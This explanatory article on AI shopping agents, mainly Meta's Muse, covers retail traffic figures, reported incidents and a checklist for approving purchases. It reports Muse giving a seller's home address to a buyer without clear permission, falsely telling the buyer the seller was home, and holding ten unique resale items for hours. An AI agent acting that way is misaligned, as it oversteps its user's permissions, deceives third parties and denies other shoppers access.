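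Holiday sales will provide a better test, but full figures for the 2026 season won't be available until it ends. During the 2025 season, traffic from AI assistants to US retail sites rose by 693.4%, while online spending rose by 6.8% to $257.8 billion, according to Sataua. The traffic figure measures visits, not sales, and large percentage increases are easier from a small base. If AI assistants had supplied one in every 1,000 visits the year before, the same growth would bring them to only about eight in 1,000.

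### What has gone wrong with Muse

The best-documented dispute about Muse involves a sale rather than a purchase. On 26 September Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse handle the sale of a used keyboard he had listed on Facebook Marketplace for 15 Canadian dollars. Muse agreed a price with a buyer and gave him Robb's address. When the buyer arrived with his wife and daughter, Muse replied "yep I'm here!", but Robb was out and knew nothing about the visit. The buyer left after about 20 minutes.

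Robb had entered his address as the pickup location but said he never gave Muse permission to share it with buyers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's report. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that he later explained that a standing permission for Marketplace messages had let Muse arrange the visit. He had expected Muse to ask him again first.

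According to CSDN, Meta's David Singleton responded that in similar cases Muse had usually followed direct instructions and asked for permission when needed. Sood (2026) reported in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that Meta was investigating. Robb told Muse never to agree to a pickup again without his confirmation, and Muse apologised. Meta does not appear to have published a finding, so there is no clear public answer about who was at fault.

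Whoever was right about the permission, the statement to a buyer that Robb was home was false. The case also shows why broad permissions are risky. A seemingly harmless permission such as "reply to messages" can let an assistant give out an address, accept a low offer or invite a stranger to visit. A shopper who lets Muse negotiate for a used jacket could have a similar problem.

Approval before payment doesn't prevent every harm to other people either. In a test by The Verge, Muse kept ten items on the luxury resale site The RealReal reserved for hours without buying them, according to Radar Digital's *Meta AI agent reserves luxury products for hours* (2026). Muse could renew each 20-minute reservation. Other shoppers couldn't buy the reserved items in the meantime, and many items on the site are one of a kind. Muse never reached the payment step, where it would have needed the shopper's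 approval.

There seems to be no reliable public account of Muse buying something its user hadn't approved, or of how Link handled a claim about a wrong order. That is mildly reassuring after several weeks and probably millions of purchases. But shoppers who receive the wrong size usually return it, and such mistakes rarely make the news.

An order the shopper approved by mistake may be the hardest to dispute. If the jacket matches its description and the approval request showed the right details, the shop has done nothing wrong and has a record of the approval to support its case. The shopper would probably have to rely on the shop's ordinary returns policy.

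### Before approving a purchase

A shopper who has compared the jacket with its product page still needs to check the order, because the agent may have changed something before checkout.

1. **The seller.** The name should match the shop the shopper chose. On a marketplace, the actual seller may be another business.
2. **The item.** The size, colour and quantity can all go wrong between the product page and the basket.
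3. **The total.** It should include delivery and tax, be in the expected currency and contain no added insurance or subscription.
4. **The delivery.** An agent may use a saved address, which is a problem if the jacket is a gift or the shopper has moved.
5. **The returns policy.** The shopper should know the deadline, who pays for postage and whether the item is a final sale. If the extra cover from Link matters, it's best to confirm beforehand that the purchase is eligible.
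6. **The permission.** Approval should apply to this order only, unless the shopper really wants the agent to buy again without asking.

If the approval request leaves out any of these details, the shopper can deny it and ask about it, or finish the order on the merchant's site. After paying, they should compare the shop's confirmation with what they approved, since a wrong size is much easier to correct before the jacket ships.
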